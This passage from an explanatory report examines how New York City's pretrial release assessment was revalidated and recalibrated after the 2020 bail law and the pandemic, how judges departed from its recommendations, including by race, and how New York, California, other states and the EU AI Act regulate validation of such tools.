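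Judges' decisions differed by race more than the new recommendations did. In the first four months, judges released 69.4 percent of Black defendants and 72.0 percent of white defendants on recognizance, according to *CJA's Updated Release Assessment* (Peterson 2020). Ludwig and Mullainathan describe this as judges turning equal recommendations into a 3-point gap. But the gap had been 7.6 points in 2014, according to the builders' report, so it had shrunk by about two-thirds. The new tool may have caused some of the drop, but so may the bail law that took effect in January 2020, in the middle of those four months.

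### After the bail law and the pandemic

The new law restricted money bail and required courts to remind people of their hearings. According to the Vera Institute of Justice (2023), which campaigns for bail reform, the city's rate of missed court dates fell from 15 percent in 2019 to 9 percent in 2021. Courts had also moved some hearings online during the pandemic, which may have made them easier to attend.

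The agency could not test the score quickly because only about 40 percent of the first cases had finished when the courts shut down in March 2020. Kitzmiller and Gewirtz (2025), in *Validation of the New York City Criminal Justice Agency Pretrial Release Assessment*, tested it on cases from 2022 and 2023. Goh, Rempel and Weill (2025), in *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*, report that in this test the score had an AUC of 0.796, and that 90 percent of the released people it had recommended for release attended every court date. The score ranked people much better after the law and the pandemic than it had on the 2014 cases.

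The percentages in the New York City Criminal Justice Agency's release assessment, however, had become badly inaccurate. The agency announced new ones on 2 March 2026 in *Updating the Data* (2026). They appear in its *Guide to Pretrial Release Assessment* (2026), where a higher score means a better chance of appearing in court.

| Score | Expected to attend every date, from 2014 cases | Expected to attend every date, since March 2026 |
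|---|---|---|
| 25 | 93% | 96% |
| 23–24 | 89% | 93% |
| 21–22 | 87% | 89% |
| 19–20 | 82% | 83% |
| 16–18 | 76% | 72% |
| 12–15 | 71% | 62% |
| 9–11 | 63% | 48% |
| 7–8 | 57% | 42% |
| 4–6 | 50% | 33% |
| 0–3 | 42% | 30% |

Low-risk defendants had become less likely to miss court, and high-risk defendants more likely. With the 2014 mix of scores, both columns give a missed-court rate of about 15 percent, so checking only the average would have revealed no problem. With the same mix, the AUC rises from 0.70 to 0.79, so the improvement in ranking does not require a different mix of scores.

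A simple base-rate correction would have done harm. If an analyst in 2021 had adjusted everyone's odds for the fall in the overall rate of missing court from 15 to 9 percent, the predicted chance for people with the best score would have dropped from 7 to 4 percent, which matches the new figure. For people with scores of 9 to 11, it would have dropped from 37 to 25 percent, but the new figure is 52 percent.

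Selective labels could explain part of the change. Before 2020, judges could use bail to hold people with low scores who worried them. The law then freed many such people, who may have been riskier than the builders had estimated from their records. Policing is another possible cause, because the agency does not score people who get a ticket to appear instead of being held. In 2022, police gave such tickets to 24 percent of people charged with misdemeanors or the lowest class of felony. If police gave tickets to the more reliable people, those left to be scored would be riskier than their records suggest.

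The agency changed the percentages but not the points or the cut-offs. A person charged with a misdemeanor who scores between 12 and 15 still gets a recommendation for release, although the form now lists a 62 percent chance of attending every court date instead of 71 percent. The builders chose that cut-off to match the number of missed court dates in 2014. Rerunning their calculation with the new rates could change the cut-off.

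Judges, meanwhile, moved away from the recommendations. The table combines Peterson's early figures with those that Goh and colleagues calculated from 251,917 arraignments.

| Most serious charge | Release recommendations followed, Nov 2019–Mar 2020 | Release recommendations followed, 2021–23 |
|---|---|---|
| Misdemeanor | 89% | 83% |
| Nonviolent felony | 67% | 51% |
| Violent felony | 44% | 30% |

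In violent felony cases, more supervised release offset about two-thirds of the decline, and more bail or detention offset the rest. When the tool recommended releasing someone charged with a violent felony, judges did so for 43 percent of white defendants and 26 percent of Black defendants. Accounting for criminal history, housing and other facts reduced that gap from 17 percentage points to 9. Goh and colleagues conclude that judges gave too much weight to criminal records and unstable housing, which the score had already counted. The online participants in Green and Chen's experiment made a similar mistake.

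Among people recommended for release, 92 percent of those facing violent charges attended every court date, slightly more than the average. Goh and colleagues suggest that adding the type of charge to the score might improve it, but they cannot tell whether judges rejected the recommendations or never looked at them. According to the Data Collaborative for Justice (2024), legislators amended the bail law again in 2022 and 2023, and in 2022 they instructed judges in every case to consider matters such as a history of using guns. Some departures from the score may reflect those instructions.

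### What the law requires

New York's bail law requires pretrial tools to be free from discrimination and "empirically validated and regularly revalidated", but it sets no interval and no minimum accuracy. The agency that runs New York City's tool published its revalidation in May 2025, five and a half years after the launch, and replaced the percentages ten months later. It is debatable whether this counts as regular revalidation.

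A 2019 California law, SB 36, requires pretrial agencies to validate their tools at least every three years and to publish information about them. The state report from California Courts (2024) gives outcomes at each PSA score, broken down by sex, offence and race. These are the figures a county needs to recalibrate the score, except that they lack outcomes for people held in jail. New Jersey Courts included a section on the PSA's performance in their report for 2022 to 2024. New Mexico's court administration commissioned a test in all of the state's judicial districts, which Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg completed in December 2025 (*Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*).

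These examples show that some states validate their tools, but not how many tools go unchecked. A duty to validate is also weak without a minimum standard for passing, since Colorado's tool counted as validated with an AUC of 0.54. Federal law requires a yearly review of PATTERN, the prison score, which exposed errors but did not get them corrected quickly. A stronger law would set deadlines for correcting errors as well as for testing.

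The European Union's AI Act imposes broader duties on "high-risk" systems, including AI that authorities use to assess whether someone will reoffend. Developers must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, state it in the instructions, and monitor the system's performance after it enters use. Agencies that use the system must monitor it too. If a system keeps learning, developers must also guard against feedback from its own outputs. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027, so nobody can yet judge compliance. Whether a fixed formula like the Dutch OXREC counts as AI under the Act is also debatable. If it doesn't, the strictest monitoring rules might not apply to the simplest tools, which courts use most.
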